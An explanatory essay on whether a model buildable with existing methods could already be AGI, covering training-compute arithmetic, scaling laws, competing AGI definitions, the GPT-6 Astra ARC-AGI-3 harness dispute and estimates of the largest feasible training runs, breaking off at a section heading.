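# Could a model that can be built today already be AGI? The question and what compute-limited views imply

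## The question, and the three questions inside it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, though writers differ widely on how capable it must be. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are large neural networks, and much of their improvement came from making them larger and training them on more data. Suppose, then, that somebody used the methods researchers already know to train the largest model that money, chips, electricity and data allow. Would that model be AGI? If not, would a larger model be, and how much larger would it need to be?

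People who argue about whether AGI could be built today are often answering different questions. One is whether a model built with existing methods would be AGI if it were large enough. Another is how large it would have to be, and a third is whether anyone could build a model of that size today. Someone who thinks no size would be enough and someone who thinks the necessary size is absurdly large will both say that AGI can't be built now. But a thousandfold fall in the cost of training would be important to the second person and nearly irrelevant to the first.

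### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A neural network's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count is the model's size. A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (2,048 tokens are roughly 1,500 English words). At each token, the network predicts the next one, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. The computation this takes is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication or addition. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two training runs three orders of magnitude apart differ a thousandfold in computation.

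A simple rule gives the approximate total for a run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the arithmetic inside the network. Producing a guess takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to shift the parameters takes about twice that again. For GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, list 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives

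6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, so the total is the same 3 × 10²³ operations.

The rule needs one adjustment for many newer models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a small part of the network, so only the active parameters count in the rule. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. With 33 trillion training tokens, the rule gives about 10²⁵ FLOP, some thirty times GPT-3's total. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would overstate the compute by a factor of more than thirty.

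### How much text for a model of a given size?

A fixed budget of FLOP can go into a big model trained on little text or a small model trained on a lot. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) recommended spending most of a tenfold larger budget on size, with a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and far less training text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on exam-like questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

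Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became the field's rule of thumb. By that standard, GPT-3 was trained on far too little text, at 1.7 tokens per parameter. Because the rule requires tokens to grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a model with ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a one-trillion-parameter model would need about 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a ten-trillion-parameter model about 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

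Developers have since moved far from 20 tokens per parameter. The rule minimises error for a fixed *training* budget and does not include what the model costs to run afterwards. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a company expecting millions of users therefore has good reason to train a smaller model for much longer than the rule implies. They also treat 20 as a calibration from actual training runs, since it does not follow exactly from the fitted formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups also found that parameters and tokens should grow equally, though one group found that better data lowers the best ratio. Among models whose parameters are public, the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold each year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

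| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 | 7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
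| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | about 670 | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Meta's Llama 3 8B took more than twice as much compute to train as GPT-3, though it has less than a twentieth as many parameters. Parameter counts alone are therefore a poor guide to the size of a training effort, so "how large would it have to be?" makes more sense as a question about compute.

### What more scale buys

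A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. This error, called the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token on average. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law, so every tenfold increase in size, data or compute cuts the loss by about the same fraction. Some of their trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Returns still diminish, because each further cut requires another tenfold increase.

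Hoffmann and colleagues split the loss into three parts. One shrinks as parameters increase, and another shrinks at nearly the same rate as training tokens increase. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses this similarity in rates to explain why the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays almost constant as budgets grow. The third part, the irreducible error, stays constant at any scale because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know how the sentence "My neighbour's dog is called" will end, however much they have read.

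The irreducible error is not a ceiling on intelligence, because people face the same unpredictability when they guess the next word, and they are generally intelligent. The harder problem is that a scaling law forecasts loss, while the question is about ability. Branwen gives an example. A model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman named Janelle improves its average error by less than 0.02 bits per character over a less capable model that guesses "he" or "she" at random. (A bit is the information in one coin flip.) Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it barely changes the loss. So even a perfect forecast of the loss would not tell us which abilities a model has at that loss.

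It is also unclear how far the curve can be trusted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls scaling laws local empirical models and warns against treating them as universal theorems, because their slopes can differ between experimental regimes. This matters far more for a forecast ten orders of magnitude ahead than for a forecast of one.

### The compute requirement and the feasible limit

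Two quantities make the question precise. The compute requirement is the amount of training compute at which existing methods would yield AGI. It is infinite if no amount would be enough. The feasible limit is the compute used in the largest training run anyone could carry out on a given date. AGI is buildable on that date if the requirement does not exceed the limit.

The limit needs a date because it changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. A developer also can't make up for a shortage of chips by training for decades, since Epoch AI sees economic reasons to expect that runs longer than about nine months are not worth it. Better algorithms can also lower the requirement by getting more out of each FLOP, so some forecasters count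 "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Boaz Barak made a rough version of this comparison in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, when the largest models had around half a trillion parameters. His bar for AGI was a system that could do the work of an above-average employee in many remote jobs. He assumed for the sake of argument that scale is all that is needed, and guessed that 10 to 100 trillion parameters might be enough. Because training cost rises with the square of size, this tenfold range in parameters gave a hundredfold range in cost, from about $50 billion to $5 trillion at the prices of the time. He thought that a system costing more than $100 billion to train might never get built, so his uncertainty about size left open whether AGI would fall under that limit.

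There are five possible answers to the whole question:

1. The requirement is infinite. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, argues that language models which predict one token after another are fundamentally incapable of human-level intelligence, since they lack world models, sensory grounding and the capacity to plan. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, summarise his position.
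2. The requirement is finite, but no physically possible computer could meet it. Branwen raised the possibility that models might have to grow by "100 orders of magnitude", as a doubt he did not share. Iris van Rooij and colleagues defend something close to this answer, with a claimed proof that learning human-like cognition from data is computationally intractable.
3. The requirement is out of reach today and will come within reach later. This is the position of the group that Sarma and colleagues call scaling maximalists, who expect continued scaling, with some help from AI-assisted research, to produce AGI as early as the late 2020s or early 2030s.
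4. The requirement is already within reach, but nobody has built the model. Branwen came near this view in 2020, when he wrote that models with trillions of parameters were affordable at perhaps $10 million to $100 million and that what was missing was the will to build them, though he did not claim that any particular affordable size would be AGI.
5. An existing model already meets the requirement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models of the time were already AGI, if an early and flawed form of it.

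These answers differ partly because people set different bars for AGI. The same model can fall in the fifth group if the bar is exam scores and in the third if the bar is working as a reliable employee.

### What counts as an existing method

All five answers depend on the phrase "existing methods", which needs a date, just as the feasible limit does. In 2020 it meant, roughly, only training a network to predict the next token. By 2026 the standard recipe had more steps. To make DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek-AI first trained on text, then made separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist learned from worked examples and then from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Finally, a single model learned to imitate all the specialists. That model can write out long reasoning before it answers. Transformer's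 *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting their compute into this kind of reasoning after the initial training and, for a time, getting gains comparable to those from a bigger model at a small fraction of the expense.

Estimates from 2020 and 2026 may both concern "existing methods" but refer to different methods. For example, a sceptic in 2020 might have held that next-token prediction would never reach AGI because it lacked any way to learn from trial and error. In 2026, the same person could say that existing methods are enough and only compute is missing, without having changed their mind, because those methods now include learning from trial and error.

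The phrase also needs a boundary, because the 6 × parameters × tokens rule leaves out long reasoning at run time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters to the Pro model's 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek-AI report that Flash does about as well as Pro on reasoning tasks when it gets a larger thinking budget, though it stays behind on factual knowledge. Computation at run time can therefore replace some model size, at least for some tasks, so a compute requirement in training FLOP is incomplete unless it also specifies how long the model may think.

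Tools raise a similar issue. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the software around it that builds its prompts, calls tools and keeps track of its state. If a harness is ordinary engineering, we should judge the whole system. Barak, who was more doubtful, thought that a very large model might be the core of a system that replaces a worker, but that the other components would probably need new ideas. On his view, we might have a large enough model and still not have AGI.

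The definition of "existing methods" matters most for brute-force search. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the best expected reward. No real computer can run it exactly, and Branwen remarks that other universal algorithms of this sort have constant factors that "require computers bigger than the universe". If such schemes count as existing methods, then some size would be enough, but for reasons that have nothing to do with neural networks. A more useful definition for late 2026 includes next-token training, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and a harness, which developers already combine, and treats exhaustive search as a separate case.

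## What would count as AGI, and whether an existing model already does

How much compute AGI requires depends on how AGI is defined. Definitions differ in what they measure (paid work, mental tasks, test scores or speed of learning) and in how much of it a system must master. AGI existed by 2023 under the most generous definition but has not yet been built under the strictest.

### The main definitions

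OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard takes this to mean that the system must be good at many kinds of work and do it without a person directing every step. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to using economic value as the measure. Which work is valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold could change even if no machine did. The charter's definition also isn't limited to desk work, so read literally it includes nursing and bricklaying.

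Some forecasters define AGI as AI that can do all cognitive work, without requiring it to do physical work. Tom Davidson, who modelled how quickly AI might automate the economy, counts a system as AGI when it could readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, sets a higher bar, requiring a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that was very bad at law could still meet the charter's definition, but not either of these.

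*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It bases its test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. To count as AGI, an AI must score 100% across ten abilities taken from the theory, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

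GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both models got zero for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to learn something new and still remember it the next day. In August 2026, 57% was still the newest score on the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the framework. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI by family, points out that the theory is independent of AI but the weights were chosen later. Different weights would change GPT-5's total, but it could not reach 100% under any weighting that counts memory storage.

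ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that runs AI benchmarks, defines AGI by how well a system learns, not by the skills it already has. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* repeats the foundation's definition of AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, sets the loosest bar for AGI. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. In his examples, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the "Levels of AGI" framework, which also separates depth of performance from breadth. If "general" requires only breadth, the first large language models were already AGI.

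### How the bar moves the compute requirement

Suppose every task has its own requirement: the least training compute at which existing methods would produce a general model that does this task well enough. Call these C₁, C₂ and so on. A bar that includes every task then has the requirement of the hardest one:

requirement for all tasks = max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

If AGI means doing "most tasks", a model needs only enough compute for just over half of them, weighted by economic value in the charter's case. Say there are five equally valuable tasks. Four need 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ FLOP, and no amount is enough for the fifth. A model then needs 10²⁶ FLOP to do most of the tasks and a thousand times more to do four, and it can't do all five with any amount of compute. Two people could agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether AGI is a matter of scale, because they require different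 shares of the tasks.

Long-term memory storage may be a task that no amount of training compute would let a bare model do. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score rose by 30 points, but the storage score stayed at zero. The parameters of a standard language model don't change while people use it, so whatever it learns in use has to be in its input or in saved notes. If more training compute never changes that, a bare model would need infinite compute to meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, even if it would need only a modest amount to meet the charter's. Two models from one company are weak evidence for this, and a harness that saves notes might solve the problem without any extra training.

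If an existing model meets a given bar for AGI, the compute required to meet that bar is no more than the model's training compute. For Agüera y Arcas's bar, the requirement is therefore at most about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, provided GPT-3 counts as one of his early general models. If a model fails to meet a bar, that suggests the requirement is higher than its training compute, assuming the developer used that compute well, but the gap could be a factor of two or a factor of a trillion.

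### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said the model came from its largest training run, which used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the arrival of AGI, "I think it might be about this model." He personally believed that OpenAI had achieved AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

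Brockman did not apply the charter's definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that when asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer had the contractual consequences it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Information Age notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently said much the same.

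In September, three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, but he did not define it. He had made a similar announcement in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI in this sense had already been achieved. Fortune (2026) observed at the time that few researchers accept such a definition, since building a successful company might not take the full range of human skills.

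Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester). Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, Fortune (2026) reports. Huang does, because Astra was trained on Nvidia's chips, but that doesn't make his claim false. The missing definition is a bigger problem, because without one the claim can't be checked. In a blog post summarised by Expansión, Marcus wrote that Astra fell short of the conventional definitions of AGI. He saw real advances in areas such as programming, but no evidence that Astra was equally capable in all areas.

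Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His bar is close to Davidson's 100% of cognitive tasks. Brockman never committed to anything so strict, so he and Walsh could both be right.

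The case for drawing the AGI line at Astra rests on particular tests, mostly ARC-AGI-3. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages many tests, Astra scores 61.2, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.9, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7, according to OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra*. If a broad average like this decided what counts as AGI, Astra would qualify only if its predecessor did too.

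### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn how the game responds, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The games draw only on basic knowledge that people share, so memorised facts are little help. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of the games.

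The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, and a system that needs many more actions loses marks. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026), so a system can score well below 100% and still do better than a typical person.

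Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on the "provider adapter", a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. The model was the same both times, but the harnesses differed in how much they let it remember.

OpenAI had explained the mechanism in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The model reasons privately before each move, but the harness ARC Prize was using at the time discarded this reasoning after every action. At the next move, the model had only its past moves and some brief notes, without the reasoning behind them. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves as well. OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning from move to move and one to replace an overlong conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth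 of the output tokens and no retraining.

Astra's results fit this explanation well. On the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 96.7% came with reasoning effort set to none and still beat the best standard result by 34 points. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims an even larger jump for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, though this is a developer's figure for its own product.

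The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, an enormous gain that the adapter can't explain. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW admits its own launch coverage did, but those scores come from different harnesses.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft OpenAI gave to journalists listed a score of 98.6%, while the published version listed 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspect that OpenAI's figures shift because it reruns tests under slightly different conditions until it gets a high score. But ARC Prize recorded 98.6% at the maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one, so OpenAI may just have switched to the better of two runs. Either way, a 1.3-point difference doesn't affect whether Astra is AGI.

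ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the world mostly doesn't. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it learns efficiently inside small closed games, but much weaker evidence about whether it can learn a job.

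### A model, a model with a harness, or many copies?

Both scores come from the same parameters, so we can't say whether Astra is AGI until we define what Astra includes. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models with retained reasoning, so a test without it measures something nobody uses.

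On memory, OpenAI has the better argument. A chess player who forgot every plan after each move would play terribly, and we would blame the amnesia. But a harness can also supply some of the reasoning. When ARC Prize looked at Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code, Astra built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint work of model and tools, because its human testers didn't even have a scratch pad. Still, Astra wrote the maze solver itself, which is different from being given one written by a programmer.

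A workable rule is to count a harness as part of the system if it is used for every task, and to count anything people build for a single task as human help. Under this rule, Astra's retained reasoning and compaction count as part of the system, because OpenAI uses these settings in its own products and says they don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

The choice changes the compute requirement. Sol's score nearly tripled without any extra training compute, so an estimate that extrapolates from models in poor harnesses will be too high. The size of the error depends on the task, because better memory helps a lot in a long game but little with a question the model can answer in one go.

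Definitions also differ on whether copies of a model can qualify as AGI together. The charter refers to "systems", so a fleet of copies could satisfy it even if no single copy could. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude this by comparing the AI with one educated adult and deliberately leaving out the combined skills of all such adults.

Running more copies of a model adds attempts but no knowledge, because the copies share the same parameters. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a piece of compiled software does. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the benchmark's tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Four copies with one attempt each should do about as well as one copy with four attempts, as long as something can recognise the right answer.

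Copies of a model help less when good work is hard to recognise. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes a case in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to write a research paper with other agents as critics. The paper grew to 182 pages because every criticism led to a new analysis and none of the agents cut anything.

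### The argument that AGI has already arrived

Agüera y Arcas bases his case on the task of predicting the next word, not on any benchmark. He argues that this task is unusual because doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that people can ask a model that has mastered it for almost anything. Musser objects that some people with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics or play chess, so language and reasoning are separable in humans. Agüera y Arcas answers that they are not separable in language models.

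Two veterans of AGI research disagree with him in the same article. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. His objection is about efficiency and is close to ARC Prize's definition. Ben Goertzel thinks Astra lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. His standard seems too high for the word "general", since many people couldn't do what he does either.

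The main academic statement of the case that AI already has human-level intelligence is a comment in *Nature* from February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, once we clear up some confusions, compare fairly and drop our bias towards human ways of thinking. They start from Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation, and they think Turing would have accepted today's systems. Fair comparison is important to their argument because no individual person can do every cognitive task, so requiring that of a machine means asking for more than human-level intelligence.

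*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply, objects that Chen and colleagues slide from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This matters because the second term now implies meeting the charter's standard or others like it. A system could have general intelligence and still be unable to do most jobs.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply at greater length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that recent claims of AGI succeed only by weakening that definition. They also think benchmarks are easy to game, including the Turing test, since a chatbot named Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of it with conversational tricks. Finally, they argue that identical behaviour can have different causes. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in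 them could also sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason abstractly.

The pigeon argument has limited force, because if the question is what a system can do, its inner workings matter only when they cause it to fail at something. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also give a behavioural example, which is more persuasive. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often gave the same ratings. But where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models answered confidently, which is the kind of mistake that would ruin a professional's reputation.

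Their claim that models struggle with long tasks has held up less well. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced material on 35 major works and a website to teach them. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors.

### How Astra fares against each definition

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. It scored 100.0% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize results reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The table applies each definition to whichever of the two models has the better evidence.

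| Definition | Does Astra or its successor meet it? |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: open-ended ability through language | Yes, as did the leading models of 2023 |
| Forrester: acts towards goals in many domains by learning, collaborating and building tools | Yes at the first of four stages, and only just, by Forrester's own scoring |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a person | In ARC-AGI-3's games with the adapter; nobody has shown it elsewhere |
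| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most valuable work | Cannot be judged for computer work; no if physical work counts |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% on ten abilities | Cannot be judged without a new score; memory storage is the obstacle |
| Davidson: readily performs 100% of cognitive tasks | Almost certainly not |
| Forecasting Research Institute: beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Almost certainly not |
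| Fridman: builds a company worth $1 billion | Nobody has shown it |

The definition in OpenAI's charter is the hardest to apply. At launch, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on the professional assignments of Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers workflows with many steps. These scores don't measure how much of the economy's work Astra can do or how often it beats a person.

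GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, would come closer, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's version of the benchmark, which has tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI did publish a result for GPT-6.2 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a gain of 6.2 percentage points over the previous Astra, but the charter's comparison is with people. Physical work is further off. Mowshowitz cites a robotics benchmark on which GPT-6.2 Astra doubled the previous record but still reached only 41%.

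The charter's other condition, autonomy, looks doubtful too. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. Every, a 30-person company, tried it on its daily work and reported that it stopped too early on coding projects and wrote worse than before. These are users' impressions, and others in the same collection are enthusiastic, especially about mathematics. But if a small company's writers and programmers would rather not use a system, it can't outdo nine in ten writers and programmers, and one clear weakness is enough to fail the two bars that cover everything.

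Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, whether a model counts as AGI may depend on its harness, the software that surrounds it. A model with no memory storage but perfect marks for everything else would score 90%. One of their sample tasks is to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed the AI the day before. OpenAI has since given Astra an experimental feature in Codex, its coding tool, that keeps notes and lets the model search earlier parts of its work. A system with notes like these might manage the novel task, but the model alone would have no record of the draft.

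Forrester reaches a different answer from the same facts because it sets a lower bar. It accepts that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends, and that Astra is a poor collaborator over months. It still counts Astra as "competent" AGI, because the first stage in its definition requires only useful work in one domain under close supervision. Forrester published that definition in August 2025, so it didn't lower the bar to fit Astra. But a system that needs close supervision falls well short of the charter's "highly autonomous systems".

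Mollick's own standard falls between Forrester's and the Forecasting Research Institute's. It requires an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do on a computer, and he says Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. He told Fable to launch a business that would earn him $20,000 in a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issues. It estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped the experiment before it could take anyone's money, partly because he doubted that Fable could handle all the tasks involved in sales and marketing. The shortcomings he found elsewhere were mostly in taste and judgement. For example, Fable's first version of the Auden course was accurate but dull, and it didn't recognize the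 dullness until he pointed it out.

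## What "buildable" means, and how large a model could be trained now

Somebody could probably train a model larger than Astra, whether or not Astra is AGI, but how much larger depends on what "could" means. A company asks what it can train with the chips it already has in one place. A government in an emergency might ask what a single project could train with all the world's chips. Forecasters usually ask what companies could build by about 2030 with the money they plan to spend. The loosest question is whether the laws of physics permit a training run of that size.

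Two people could agree that AGI takes 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and still disagree about whether it is buildable in late 2026. The world's chips together could do a training run of that size in 100 days, but no single data centre could do it even in nine months.

### One company's cluster

Suppose a company has 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each with a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and trains a model on them for 100 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they average 35% of their peak speed. Then

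10⁵ chips × (2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) × 0.35 × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

These inputs are realistic. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, a peak of about 4 × 10¹² operations per joule at roughly one kilowatt, or 4 × 10¹⁵ per second. This vendor figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Without them the speed is about half, and the faster Blackwell versions reach 2.5 × 10¹⁵. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, Nvidia's previous generation of chip, for 72 days. At full speed the chips would have done about 10²⁶ FLOP, and the run took 4 × 10²⁵, so utilisation was about 40%.

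With 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × 20 × parameters², or 120 × parameters². A budget of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore enough to train a model with about 2.5 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, the 2.5 trillion would be the active parameters, and the total could be many times larger.

A cluster like this was not unusual by 2026. OpenAI trained Astra on at least as many chips, though the number of chips alone doesn't determine how much compute the run used.

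Analysts compare data centres that use different chips by converting their computing capacity into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The largest data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI projected in June 2026 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. A later estimate is similar. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a Chinese site 81,000 H100-equivalents in November, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts that at 7% of Colossus 2, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

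An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100 days on Colossus 2 at 35% utilisation would yield about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to train a model with 5 trillion parameters. Nine months would yield 9 × 10²⁷, and switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast, could raise this to nearly 2 × 10²⁸. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month, and expected Colossus 2 to more than double this by the end of 2026. With GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this estimate also gives roughly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 100 days on Colossus 2.

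No company is likely to give a whole site to one run for that long. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor. Epoch AI found that training, experiments and serving users each account for about a third of AI's power demand.

The largest training run with a published estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. There seems to be no published estimate for any closed model from 2026, including Astra. If training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year, as it had since 2020, the largest run of late 2026 would be around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Some company may therefore already be close to the limit of a single site.

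### All the world's chips

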